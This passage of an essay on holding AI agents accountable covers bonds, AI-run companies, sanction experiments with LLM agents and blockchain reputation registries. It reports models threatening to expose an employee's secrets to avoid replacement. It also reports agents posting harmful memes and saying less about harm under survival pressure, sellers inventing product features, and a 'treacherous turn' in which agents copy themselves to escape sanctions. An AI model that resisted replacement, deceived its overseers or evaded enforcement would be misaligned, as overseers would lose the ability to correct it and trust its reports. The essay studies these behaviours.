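A bond could also consist of compute. For example, an agent might have to prepay 1,000 hours with the company that runs its chips, and forfeit 400 of them for proven misconduct. Leibo and colleagues include compulsory payment for compute among the sanctions authorities could use against agents. The company could enforce this by cutting off service, even if the agent kept its money somewhere no court could reach. But the victim would need cash, so somebody would have to resell the hours. If the company kept them instead, it would profit from a false accusation. An agent with an account at a second data centre might also lose very little.

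Maritime law offers a precedent for agents without an identifiable owner. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or has hidden behind shell companies. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then caused harm, a court could seize its working capital or "arrest" its software.

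A ship is much better security than a program because it is valuable and can only be in one place at a time. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could respond to a sanction by copying itself and obtaining new credentials. They compare this to a "phoenix company", which owners set up to continue their business without its old debts.

### The dispute over companies without human owners

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The Commission shelved the idea of electronic persons.

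Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, and legislators in other states have introduced similar bills. An A-corp might be compatible with these laws, because the legal person would be a company with a human owner. But it would conflict with ordinary company law in places such as Delaware, which requires directors to be human. Arbel and colleagues point out that Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise some organisations that govern themselves through software.

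In mid-2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. Unlike Arbel and colleagues, he does not require a human owner. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody could hold such an agent accountable, since it has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Milei replied that if an agent values its survival or its resources, then "bankruptcy, confiscation of assets, or forced liquidation" could deter it.

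*Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an August 2026 essay by the economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson, examines what would have to be true for Milei to be right. It considers agents that nobody can usefully trace to an accountable person or institution, perhaps because somebody released them deliberately, or because their owner has died or lives in North Korea. Cowen and Pearson ask whether requiring these agents to hold capital would make them more careful, as capital rules are meant to do for banks. They present this as a thought experiment and don't recommend it.

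The requirement works only if something persists from the harmful act until the penalty and values money, and if a legal system can find the money and take it. Cowen and Pearson are fairly optimistic that agents will value money, for much the same reason as Arbel and colleagues. Even an agent that only wanted to read Proust all day would need money for compute. But an agent might rewrite its own instructions so that fines no longer affected its decisions, since a threat is less useful against someone who won't respond to it. Governments limit their power to negotiate with kidnappers for a similar reason.

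Cowen and Pearson are more doubtful about persistence. An ownerless agent's company has no human owners or managers to feel a fine. A court would punish the company, but the combination of model, software and stored notes that made the decision could abandon the company. Cowen and Pearson call this the "incidence problem". The agent could also act without using its key, operate through several companies, or leak the key so that its signature no longer proved anything.

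Cowen and Pearson would therefore make it harder for an agent to operate without registering. Data centres could refuse to serve unregistered agents, and anyone who dealt with them could become liable for their conduct. Some agents would still run on privately owned hardware, use stolen credentials or pay people to open bank accounts for them. Cowen and Pearson admit that the system would mainly catch "the agent that was mostly law-abiding to begin with". Another problem is that an agent that needs capital to register must first borrow it or earn it while unregistered.

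Their conclusion supports only part of Milei's claim. Losing money might make a mostly well-behaved agent more cautious, as the threat of a ticket makes most drivers slow down, but it probably wouldn't stop a malicious one. An agent might even treat a fine as the price of misbehaving. Milei's harshest penalties could be the most dangerous, because an agent facing liquidation has nothing left to lose by breaking more rules, while one facing a moderate fine still does.

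They have more confidence in compensation, which doesn't depend on the agent's psychology. It requires only that the agent has enough money and that a court can seize it.

### Owners who use the entity as a shield

An A-corp could also protect its human owner at the victim's expense. If a court held the building firm liable for the supplier's corrupted records, the firm would owe the full $40,000. If the assistant instead belonged to an A-corp with $15,000, and the owner's liability were limited to that amount, the supplier would lose at least $25,000. An owner who expected trouble would have put less money into the A-corp.

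Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability anyway, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They also argue that punishing an owner who couldn't reasonably have prevented the harm deters nothing. An owner who ordered the wrongdoing, or who negligently built a dangerous agent, would remain liable. Courts could also impose personal liability on owners who gave the A-corp too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it to conceal fraud. Arbel and colleagues want judges to use these powers aggressively, and would accept unlimited liability if it proved necessary.

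An owner might instead create a separate A-corp for every job and give each one very little money. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration fees and capital requirements would discourage this, and that AT&T hasn't split itself into millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. This is a fair answer for a large company, which would find so many subsidiaries hard to manage. Cowen and Pearson doubt that it applies to an ownerless agent, which may have no internal organisation to disrupt.

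Arbel and colleagues recognise that an owner who disliked how the agents used the A-corp's money could also pay it all to herself as a dividend and close the business. They think she might leave the agents some, as a kind of salary, if they were earning well for her. Her right to withdraw the money keeps it under human control but weakens the agents' stake. Money that may be gone next month is worth less to an agent that needs it for later work, just as a wage premium is worth less to a worker who expects to leave.

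### Agents that become rich or powerful

An agent might obey the law only until it is strong enough to ignore it, which AI safety researchers call a "treacherous turn". Owning property could help it gain that strength. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent with bad goals would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp would make it seek them where the authorities can see and confiscate them. They also argue that an agent with a lawful way to pursue its goals would have less reason to rebel, and that other A-corps that profit from trade would want to stop any agent that threatened the legal order.

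These replies are most convincing while the agent is still weak. Confiscation works only while the state can enforce it, and an agent that expects to escape enforcement soon has less reason to fear losing its assets. The other A-corps may also be a poor defence if many of them run on the same model and share its goals.

Wealth could also pass out of human control without any rebellion, as successful A-corps came to own more of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that the profits from automation might otherwise go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. They could also forbid AI agents to operate in critical industries, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record. These measures depend on voters and legislators staying independent of the A-corps. Cowen and Pearson worry that the agents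 that pursue money most ruthlessly, with the fewest other goals, may accumulate the most of it and end up with the most power.

### Assets smaller than the harm

An A-corp can also be judgment-proof, meaning that it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. The building firm's A-corp can lose only $15,000, so it has no more financial reason to avoid $40 million of damage than $40,000.

A higher capital requirement would help up to a point. If the United States required banks to hold capital equal to 80% of their assets, much of their lending would move to less regulated firms. Agents might similarly move to countries or networks with lower requirements. Cowen and Pearson suggest compulsory insurance as an alternative, but an agent that could abandon its legal identity after a claim would also escape the resulting increase in its premium.

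The amount at risk could instead be kept within limits.

 

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes a ceiling on the total penalties in an agent's current contracts. The ceiling depends on the agent's lowest score on tests of whether it obeys constraints, resists invented facts and responds to ethical objections, and it falls over time unless the agent passes the tests again. This would stop an agent from promising far more than its test results justify, but it applies only to work that a program can check. The ceiling also covers only penalties agreed in advance, so it does not address harm to outsiders such as the supplier whose records the assistant corrupted, which had no contract with the assistant.

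Money can't repair every harm either. An agent that publishes a patient's psychiatric records can't pay to make them private again. Arbel and colleagues mention "catastrophic one-shot harms" as an objection to their proposal but don't answer it separately. An A-corp that caused such a disaster would go bankrupt, and its owner might lose only what she had invested.

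## Does a sanction change how an agent behaves?

A court might fine the building firm's A-corp $10,000 for something its assistant did. Arbel and colleagues want the fine to change what the assistant does next time, which could happen in three ways. The first is deterrence, in which the assistant knows a fine is likely and acts to avoid it. The second is retraining, in which the company that built the model uses the episode as a bad example to train the model out of the habit. The third is restriction, in which somebody, without retraining the model, takes away its access to the bank account, adds a check to the harness, or replaces it with a different model.

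People who think that only humans and companies can answer for an agent rely on a penalty large enough to make a company retrain or restrict it. A bond posted by a provider works the same way. An insurer relies mostly on restriction, because it can refuse to cover an assistant that lacks a particular check. None of these arrangements requires the assistant to care about anything. Arbel and colleagues' proposal does require deterrence, at least for the AI manager that holds the A-corp's key. An A-corp that keeps losing money will eventually close whether or not its agents respond to fines, but only after they have done the damage.

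Restriction is the most dependable route, but it can be disruptive. A company that fires one careless programmer out of a hundred loses 1% of its programmers. If a hundred instances of one model do the same work and one does something careless, the company can't solve the problem by dismissing only that instance. The others would probably have done the same, so it has to change all of them or none. Switching providers may not help if the new provider's assistant runs on the same model.

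Hu and Rong, in *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability*, doubt that penalties can affect today's agents at all. They argue that a sanction works only if it lands on something with a boundary, builds up there, and causes a lasting change that alters its later behavior. In their view, a person's brain meets these conditions but an agent meets none of them, because it is a loose assembly of model, instructions, tools, stored notes and passwords that anyone can copy, reset or take apart. An A-corp would give this assembly a legal name without making it any more responsive to sanctions. Until somebody builds agents that do respond, they would keep important work under people who have real control over the agent, liability in proportion to that control, and the authority to shut the agent down.

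A sanction may work even on an agent that has no memory of being punished. Most drivers slow down for speed cameras without ever having had a ticket, because they know the rule. Similarly, a harness can put a rule in the instructions of a new instance that has no memory. Several researchers have tested whether this changes the instance's behavior.

### Posts that moderators remove

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, post memes on a simulated social media site. In each round, an agent read about a real event, chose one of several memes about it, and picked a community to post it in. Popular posts earned points. Some memes were harmful, for example because they contained slurs or presented an invented claim about a politician as fact. The agents knew that an offensive meme had a 30% chance of being removed and that they would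 lose points if it was, but not how many.

In the right community, a meme with a popularity score of b earned the agent 6b points if it stayed up and lost it 4b if moderators removed it. A harmful meme had a 30% chance of removal, so it earned 0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b on average, while an equally popular harmless one earned 6b. An agent that knew these numbers and followed the deterrence condition would never have posted a harmful meme. Yet even without special pressure, eight of the ten models chose one in 26% to 46% of rounds, and the other two did so in more than 70%.

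The ten models then competed in a tournament. They chose harmful posts in 63.3% of the rounds that followed a removal and 34.5% of the rounds that followed a clean round. Sakib and colleagues conclude that removal doesn't deter harmful posts. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that punishment made the agents behave worse.

But the rounds after a removal come disproportionately from the models that most often choose harmful posts. Gemma3-27B chose harmful posts in 91.7% of its rounds, and moderators removed 25% of its posts. Gemini 3 Flash chose them in 29.2% of its rounds and had 12.5% of its posts removed. A round after a removal was therefore twice as likely to be Gemma's as Gemini's, and Gemma would probably have posted something harmful anyway. The gap could appear even if no agent reacted to removal.

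This probably explains only part of the gap. If every agent had kept to its own average regardless of what happened to its last post, the published averages imply that the rate of harmful posts would have been about 50% after a removal and 45% after a clean round, which accounts for 5 points of the 29-point gap. The averages also imply a higher overall rate than the two pooled rates do, about 46% against 40%, so it is hard to tell what caused the rest. A fairer test would compare each agent's rounds after a removal with its other rounds, but Sakib and colleagues don't report one.

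In a better test of deterrence, the researchers raised the risk of removal from 30% to 50% and told the agents. Harmful choices rose from 30.3% to 36.4% in the neutral version of the game, and from 40.4% to 42.6% when agents were under pressure to survive. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but the results show no sign that the higher risk reduced harmful choices. When the researchers instead lowered the risk to 20%, four models under pressure chose harmful posts 8 to 17 percentage points more often, while the same models without pressure hardly changed. So a lower risk of removal may encourage misconduct by agents under pressure, even if a higher risk doesn't deter it.

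The harm at stake was also often modest. The researchers re-examined 380 of the "harmful" choices and judged 228 to be merely edgy. A model might reasonably treat a crude joke about a celebrity as less serious than paying a forger.

Sakib and colleagues also tried restriction by having another model check each choice before it took effect. GPT-5.1 caught only a third of the harmful ones. A much smaller model trained on records of the game made the right decision 97.5% of the time. However, its input included the label that marked a meme as harmful, so this figure probably overstates its ability.

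### Games with a punishment stage

Economists often study punishment with a public goods game. In one version, four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token contributed returns 1.6 tokens to the group, split equally, so the contributor gets back only 0.4 and a selfish player contributes nothing. Human players usually start by contributing about half their tokens and give less over time. If they can pay one token to deduct three from another player, they punish people who contribute little, and contributions in the final round rise by about 12 tokens.

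In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) repeated the experiment with six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The punishment stage didn't raise contributions at any size. In the final round, contributions were between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens lower than in games without punishment.

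Punishing the wrong players may explain some of this. Three of the six model sizes tended to punish the players who had contributed most, which gives players no reason to contribute more. But the largest model mostly punished low contributors, as people do, and its contributions still fell from 8.01 tokens to 7.50. Some punishments also went unrecorded because the software counted any answer it couldn't read as a zero.

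Teo attributes the lower contributions to what the sanctions cost the players, because calling the sanctions "fees" or "deductions" instead of "punishments" made no consistent difference.

The study's main finding, which comes from games without a punishment stage, is that the models don't adjust during a game. In level-k theory, a level-1 player responds to people who choose without thinking, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. According to Teo, training sets each model's level for each broad type of game, and the model stays at that level whatever happens. Teo told some models that they had reached the final round, when selfish players have nothing left to gain from seeming cooperative. The largest one kept contributing as before in nearly every test, which suggests that a fine would do little to change how such an agent behaves.

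Larger models may behave differently. Teo cites a benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which models stop cooperating in the last round when a game has a known end. Those models' behavior evidently depends on what they stand to gain, which is necessary for deterrence but also makes them quicker to exploit a last round.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran games with seven agents each. In every round, each agent chose between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and one that didn't. Each game lasted 15 rounds, and most models played five games.

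| Player | Average contribution (out of 20) | Rounds in the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, in an earlier study | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.07 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama matched the human players almost exactly but hardly ever punished anyone. It doesn't seem to have cooperated out of fear of punishment. When the researchers made each punishment take away one token instead of three, its average contribution was 18.80. Agents that cooperated well mentioned avoiding punishment in about 13.5% of their explanations for contributing, and the benefits of cooperation in 91.5%. Their stated reasons may not be the real ones, but they fit the behaviour here.

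The models that cooperated least tended to be those trained to reason at length before answering. One of these, o1-mini, contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of cases. It also mostly joined the group where nobody could punish it, as a person planning to free-ride might. Similarly, an agent that can choose its customers could avoid those that demand a bond.

These games offer indirect support for retraining. Under identical rules, Llama gave more than three times as much as o1-mini, so a difference in how developers trained two models mattered far more than the strength of the punishment. Teo also found, within one family of models, that whether a model had received the extra training that teaches it to follow instructions affected opening contributions more than any other setting in the study. But neither study retrained a model on penalised conduct. Like Arbel and colleagues' puppy, a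 model might learn something narrower from that than its developer intended.

### Sellers that lose their rating

Customers' complaints can also act as a penalty, and a marketplace can collect them without knowing who is telling the truth. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online marketplace in which models wrote the listings for real products. The models often invented features such as waterproofing to compete with rivals. Telling them to be honest didn't help much, since models under competitive pressure still made things up in 63% to 80% of cases.

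In the simulation each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which it sees as a rating out of five stars. Sellers with higher ratings attract more buyers. After each round the marketplace looks at D, the share of buyers who complained, and lowers the seller's reputation by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here τ allows for the few satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues set it at 7.5%, so a seller loses nothing if a smaller share of buyers complain. The marketplace chooses c, the overall strength of the penalty. The λ term makes the penalty heavier for highly rated sellers, on the assumption that buyers trust them more and so complain less often when misled. Yang and colleagues put λ at about 3.6. If c is 1 and 17.5% of buyers complain, a five-star seller loses 1 × 4.6 × 0.10 = 0.46, or 2.3 stars, and a 2.5-star seller loses 1.4 stars. Reputation then recovers gradually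 in later rounds.

The allowance protects honest sellers, who kept all their sales under this rule but only 91% under a strong flat penalty that counted every complaint. Buyers benefit even if a dishonest seller never changes, because a seller with a poor rating sells less. This restriction by the market works on any model.

Deterrence was much weaker. The penalty alone barely changed how much the sellers fabricated, although each seller could see its own rating and sales. Sellers changed their behavior only when the software added a note after their reputation fell. In the note, the software reported the drop in score and sales, attributed it to whatever the seller had changed in its last listing, and told the seller to undo the change. When the note stayed in view for the rest of the game, the share of invented claims fell by 57 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B and 62 for Llama-3.3-70B,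 the two openly available models, and by 17 for GPT-4.1-mini and 34 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. If the note disappeared once the rating recovered, sellers went back to inventing features.

Yang and colleagues describe this as honesty out of self-interest, because sellers that lost nothing by lying carried on lying. They also gave some penalised sellers a neutral note at the same moments, and it had no effect. But the neutral note only asked sellers to review their approach to their listings, while the real one told them to "Reverse that specific change this round," so the sellers who received it may simply have obeyed. The researchers could test this by sending the real note to sellers whose ratings had stayed high.

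Knowing about the penalty wasn't enough to keep sellers honest. When the instructions explained in every round that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales, many sellers repeated this reasoning correctly but still invented about half of the features they added. Hu and Rong describe a similar pattern in people with damage to one part of the brain, who can explain why a gamble is bad and predict that they will lose, yet keep choosing it. A saved line of text, however, did stop the sellers relapsing. It is a crude version of the lasting change that Hu and Rong say agents lack, although anyone who can edit the file can delete the line.

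Some evidence suggests that a written threat can work without the note. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues compared six ways of asking for honesty, and only a warning about complaints and penalties made a large difference. With the warning, fabrication fell to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but it was still 81% for Gemma and 72% for Llama.

The method fails if misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones, because the marketplace then can't tell a liar from an honest seller with bad luck. A calculating seller could also lie just enough to stay within the allowance. When the researchers told models to try this, the models lied too much and lost their ratings, but a more capable model might judge it better. The forged invoice would be a harder case still, because the owner of the building firm may not complain for weeks, and the instance that paid the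 invoice will have finished long before then.

### Threats of replacement

Agents seem to respond less to losing points than to the risk of being removed from the game. Sakib and colleagues tested several kinds of pressure separately, in 1,089 decisions by three models. Threatening language, a higher target and an order to score as many points as possible each made no clear difference to the rate of harmful choices. A rule that would eliminate agents for scoring too little raised that rate from 29.6% to 38.8%, even when it was worded calmly.

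The rule targeted low scores, so the agents' only reason to avoid harmful posts was that those posts scored badly. The agents seem to have assumed that harmful posts scored well. An owner could create a similar problem by telling her assistant that she will replace it unless it clears 300 invoices a day. It might then stop asking anyone to phone suppliers, because calls take time.

In 2025, AI developers and other researchers tested more direct threats. Typically, a model worked as an assistant in a fictional company and learned from the company's emails that it was about to be replaced. Some models tried to prevent this, for example by threatening to reveal an employee's secrets. The researchers had deliberately left them few harmless ways to avoid replacement, so the tests don't show how often an agent would do this in ordinary work. But they do suggest that a threat can provoke worse conduct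 than it was meant to prevent. This is a particular problem for the idea of liquidating an A-corp, since the agent that runs it would be in much the same position as a model about to be replaced.

Pressure may also make agents less open about what they are doing. GPT-5.1 mentioned some harm or risk every time it chose a harmful meme in the neutral game, but only 43% of the time under pressure to survive. Models that saw 92 of the memes outside the game called 81 of them harmful, but agents under pressure in the game mentioned harm for only 49. The count relied on a list of words such as "offensive" and "risky", so it is rough. When the models advised a client instead of playing for themselves, they mentioned harm more often, but they also recommended harmful memes more often than they had chosen them. If a stake has the same effect outside the game, an agent with something to lose will give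 a less useful account of its conduct to whoever judges it.

### Whether stakes bring out effort

Kolt's argument that agents do harm mostly through incompetence is also an objection to giving them a stake. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the threat of dismissal gets workers to put in effort they would otherwise hold back. But if an agent that pays a forged invoice is already doing its best, a fine will not improve its work.

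This seems right about some failures but not others. Both the sellers in the marketplace and the models in the meme game were able to behave better. The sellers had a list of their products' true features but invented others anyway, and the models could usually recognise a harmful meme when asked.

A provider could measure how much of the invoice problem is due to lack of ability by testing the assistant with and without an instruction to compare every account number with the firm's records. Suppose it pays 40 out of 100 forged invoices without the instruction and 15 with it. A stake might prevent some of the 25 payments that the instruction prevents, but the instruction does so without giving the assistant any money to protect. A stake is unlikely to do much about the other 15. Instructions don't always work this well, as the dishonest sellers show, so penalties may still help where an agent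 knows the rule and breaks it.

An agent's effort also depends partly on its settings. Developers let customers choose how long some models reason before answering, and longer reasoning costs more. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o3-mini at its low, medium and high settings, and its average contribution rose from 9.28 to 11.07 to 12.57 tokens, although they could afford only one game at the highest setting. If the assistant misses forgeries because its provider chose a cheaper setting, penalizing the provider is more likely to change that than penalizing the assistant.

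### From points to money

Most of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced with more capable ones. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues finished theirs in March 2025, and the largest model in Teo's study is small by current standards. Only Sakib and colleagues included models as recent as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In their single-player tests, survival pressure increased harmful choices in all ten models, and four of the more capable ones, including GPT-5.1, had the largest increases. The problem doesn't appear to be limited to weak models, but we can't infer much from these tests about how a newer model would respond to a well-designed fine. A model that reasons better about its own interests might be easier to deter when detection is likely, but more willing to misbehave when it's unlikely.

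The kind of penalty matters more than the age of the models. In all four studies, an agent that lost points, tokens or sales could still think for as long and use the same tools in the next round. Arbel and colleagues expect agents to protect money because it buys the compute they need for their goals, but nothing the agents could lose in these games bought compute. An experiment closer to their proposal would let an agent run a business for several months, pay for its own compute out of the proceeds, and lose some of the money each time it broke a rule. The researchers would have to vary the fines at random, so that the agents with the largest fines weren't simply the ones that behaved worst.

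## Can a bad reputation follow an agent?

A bad reputation can punish an agent even if no court can find it and collect a fine, as long as customers hear about the misconduct and go elsewhere. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) explains how this can keep a seller honest. Customers pay somewhat more than the product costs to make, and stop buying if the quality disappoints them. A seller that cheats therefore makes a one-time gain but loses the extra income for good. A provider whose good name brings in an extra $5,000 a year has as much to lose as the bookkeeper with the wage premium.

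AI agents could spread the news much better than people do. The owner of the building firm may tell a few other builders that her assistant paid a forger, but most of the provider's customers will never hear about it. If agents posted complaints to a shared public record, other agents could check it in a second before each deal. Even agents that didn't care about their reputations would lose business, like the dishonest sellers in Yang and colleagues' simulated marketplace. A false complaint would spread just as fast, though, so it matters who can write to the record.

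The record also has to stay with whoever earned it. Klein and Leffler noted that sellers spend heavily on signs and advertising, which become worthless if the seller gets a bad reputation. This spending shows customers that the seller has something to lose, whereas an agent's name can cost almost nothing.

### Starting again under a new name

An agent's owner can escape a bad reputation by opening a new account in seconds, whereas a builder would have to move to another town, which is expensive, and might still be recognised there. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how this kind of whitewashing affects everyone else. In the model, strangers meet at random many times, and in each meeting they can cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but anyone can swap an old name for a new one, so a cheat who has just changed names looks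 exactly like an honest newcomer. If people welcomed newcomers, the best strategy would be to cheat at every meeting and change names each time.

When players can easily change names, cooperation can still survive if established players treat all newcomers badly at first. Friedman and Resnick call this making newcomers pay their dues. It gives a player with a good record a reason to keep it, because a new name means paying dues again. Suppose a player can gain $100 by cheating on a job. If customers make every newcomer do ten jobs at $10 below the usual price, changing names costs the cheat that $100. But honest newcomers lose $100 too. Friedman and Resnick proved that when players sometimes make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than this one.

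A market could charge an entry fee instead. People could then trust newcomers immediately, but the fee would keep out anyone who expected to earn little. Friedman and Resnick also suggested that an authority give each person one free name that they can never replace, and use encryption so that it can't learn who uses which name.

That solution relies on there being only one of each person. The owner of an AI agent can start a thousand copies, and each could claim to be a new agent that needs its one name. The authority would have to limit the names given to each owner, so it would need the link from agent to owner that Arbel and colleagues call thin identity.

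Someone who can easily get new names can also use many of them at once. These are called Sybil identities, false identities run by one party, often to inflate or damage ratings. A provider could create fifty fake customers to praise its assistant and fifty more to complain about a competitor's.

### A better reputation is worth more to a thief

In Friedman and Resnick's model, the gain from cheating doesn't depend on the cheat's reputation. *Tempting the Agent* drops this assumption, because customers entrust more money to an agent with a good reputation, so it can steal more.

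Reputation in this model has a level, meaning how good the ratings are, and a depth, meaning how much evidence supports them. Five stars from 3,000 customers attract more business than five stars from three. Level and depth together determine how much money customers entrust to the agent in each period. An honest agent earns a fee on that money, while a dishonest one takes part of it, pays a fixed cost to start again, and continues with a poor reputation. The market may also require a stake in proportion to the money entrusted. An agent forfeits the stake if it cheats, but locking it up costs honest agents money too.

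Let v be the volume, θ the share that the agent can steal, f the fee per dollar, R the cost of starting again, s the stake per dollar of volume, and a the cost of locking up each dollar of stake. Looking only at the current period, cheating pays more than honest work if

(θ − s) × v − R > (f − a × s) × v

Suppose the agent handles $1,000, can steal half of it, earns a 5% fee, pays $10 to start again, and loses 2 cents on each dollar staked. With no stake, cheating nets $490 and honest work nets $50. With a stake of $449, each nets about $41. Cheating pays more in that period unless the stake exceeds about 45% of the money the agent handles.

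An agent that handles only $20 needs no stake, because it can steal $10 and would spend all of that on starting again. An agent that handles $10,000 needs a stake of about 46%. A fixed re-entry cost therefore stops small-scale cheating but hardly affects an agent with an established name.

These figures are optimistic in some respects. They leave out the cost of doing good work, which makes honesty less profitable, and they assume that a cheat always loses its stake. If the cheat lost its stake only half the time, the stake would have to exceed 90% of the volume.

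The prospect of future income can discourage an agent from stealing. Suppose an honest agent expects to earn $50 every period and values each period's income at 95% of the previous period's. This income is worth $50 ÷ 0.05, or $1,000, in total, which is twice the $500 the agent could steal. If that figure is 80% instead of 95%, the total is only $250, or half of what the agent could steal.

The dividing line is 90%. *Tempting the Agent* shows that, when reputations change slowly, a better reputation gives an agent more reason to be honest if it is above this line, but makes cheating more attractive if it is below. An agent below the line therefore becomes more dangerous as customers come to trust it. An agent with frequent customers is more likely to be above the line, because it doesn't have to wait long for its next fee.

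For the agent at 80%, the necessary stake depends on how easily it can win back business under a new name after cheating. If the new name never attracted any business, a stake of about 27% would be enough. If it could win back all its business by the next period, its future income would be the same whether it cheated or not, so it would need the full 45%. Anything that slows a cheat's recovery reduces the stake needed.

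The choice of punishment also matters. A market could lower a cheat's rating and let it keep its name, or make it start afresh. A cheat that keeps its name also keeps the depth of its record, and so keeps some of its customers. In the simulations, cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations when a cheat had to start afresh. Whitewashing is therefore only part of the problem, because an agent may also cheat and keep a name that still attracts customers.

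Large stakes make extra business less profitable, which gives honest agents less reason to do good work. The sensible stake is therefore the smallest one that deters cheating. Agents in the model also put in less effort as their ratings rise, since they have less to gain from improving them further. But they put in more effort as the record gets deeper, whereas managers in Holmstrom's model put in less as their records get longer. Holmstrom's employers learn less from each new result, while in this model a new rating always counts for the same amount.

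### What a public record looks like in practice

Some AI agents already have a public record of this kind. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for identifying and rating agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, and its registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a digital token, with a link to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. Customers leave scores in the reputation registry and choose labels for them, such as "uptime" or "quality". The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work.

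In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The registry for independent checks had not yet opened on any of the three.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
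| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Suspected Sybil reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once suspected reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Most of the 173,473 registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. The agents in the table's second row had declared a service, but that doesn't prove the service worked. But bulk registration can be innocent. An account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all of them on to other addresses.

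The ratings are hard to interpret because the standard doesn't fix a scale. Some reviewers who used the label "review" scored agents out of five and others out of 100, while a few hundred entries record an agent's revenue. The registry can average whatever numbers it receives, and it accepts extremely large ones. The most-rated agent averaged 99.9 across 1,552 ratings, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. One perfect score would also have lifted the typical agent's average above 90 on all three blockchains.

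Few ratings came with any evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings included no proof of payment and no link to a task. The software stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get round this by opening another wallet.

Xiong and colleagues looked for such wallets by tracing where each reviewer's wallet got its first money, and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source. Shared funding isn't proof of cheating, since a platform that sets up wallets for its customers could leave the same trail. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents and gave them similar scores with identical labels, which looks automated. Among agents with both suspected and unsuspected ratings, the suspected ratings typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so not all of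 the activity looks like self-promotion.

There wasn't yet much to steal, as the typical agent on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received 70 cents. That is still 259 times the cost of a rating, and the market has grown since. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 registered identities across blockchain-based agent markets by October 2026.

The standard warns that simple averages are vulnerable to Sybil identities. Under it, customers choose which reviewers to believe, and other companies are expected to develop better scores. Xiong and colleagues found that the systems for judging reviewers did not exist yet.

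### Making false ratings expensive

Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each label and a standard test of whether an agent is active. They would replace the average with a median or something similar, limit each reviewer's influence on a score, and treat wallets funded from the same source as one reviewer. They also want ratings to include proof of payment, and they want the cost of changing a score to rise with the amount of business that depends on it.

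A median stops one absurd rating from ruining a score, but it doesn't help much when an agent has few ratings. Rated agents on Base had about four each, and five false ratings would outnumber those for less than 2 cents in total. Even the agent with 1,552 ratings could be outvoted for about $4 at Base prices, so the price of a rating matters more than how ratings are averaged.

Requiring proof of payment would do little to make fake reviews more expensive if a provider secretly controlled both the paying and receiving wallets. The provider could pay itself $1,000, leave a glowing review and lose only the transaction fee.

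Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve to make such payments useless. It replaces the public score with limits on how much each agent trusts particular others. Suppose the building firm's assistant trusts a timber merchant's agent with up to $500, and the merchant's agent trusts a haulier's agent with up to $300. The assistant can then pay the haulier up to $300, even though they have never dealt with each other. The payment uses up trust along the chain. If the assistant then reports that the job went well, that trust is restored, and the assistant also gains direct trust in the haulier equal to the payment. If it reports that the job went badly, the used trust is permanently lost.

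If the haulier is a fraud with 10,000 false identities, those identities can trust and pay one another without limit, but honest agents' money can reach them only through the trust that honest agents have extended. If that trust totals $300, honest agents can have no more than $300 at risk at any one time. In tests with up to 10,000 false, or "Sybil", identities, possible losses stayed within the limit, and authorising a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents.

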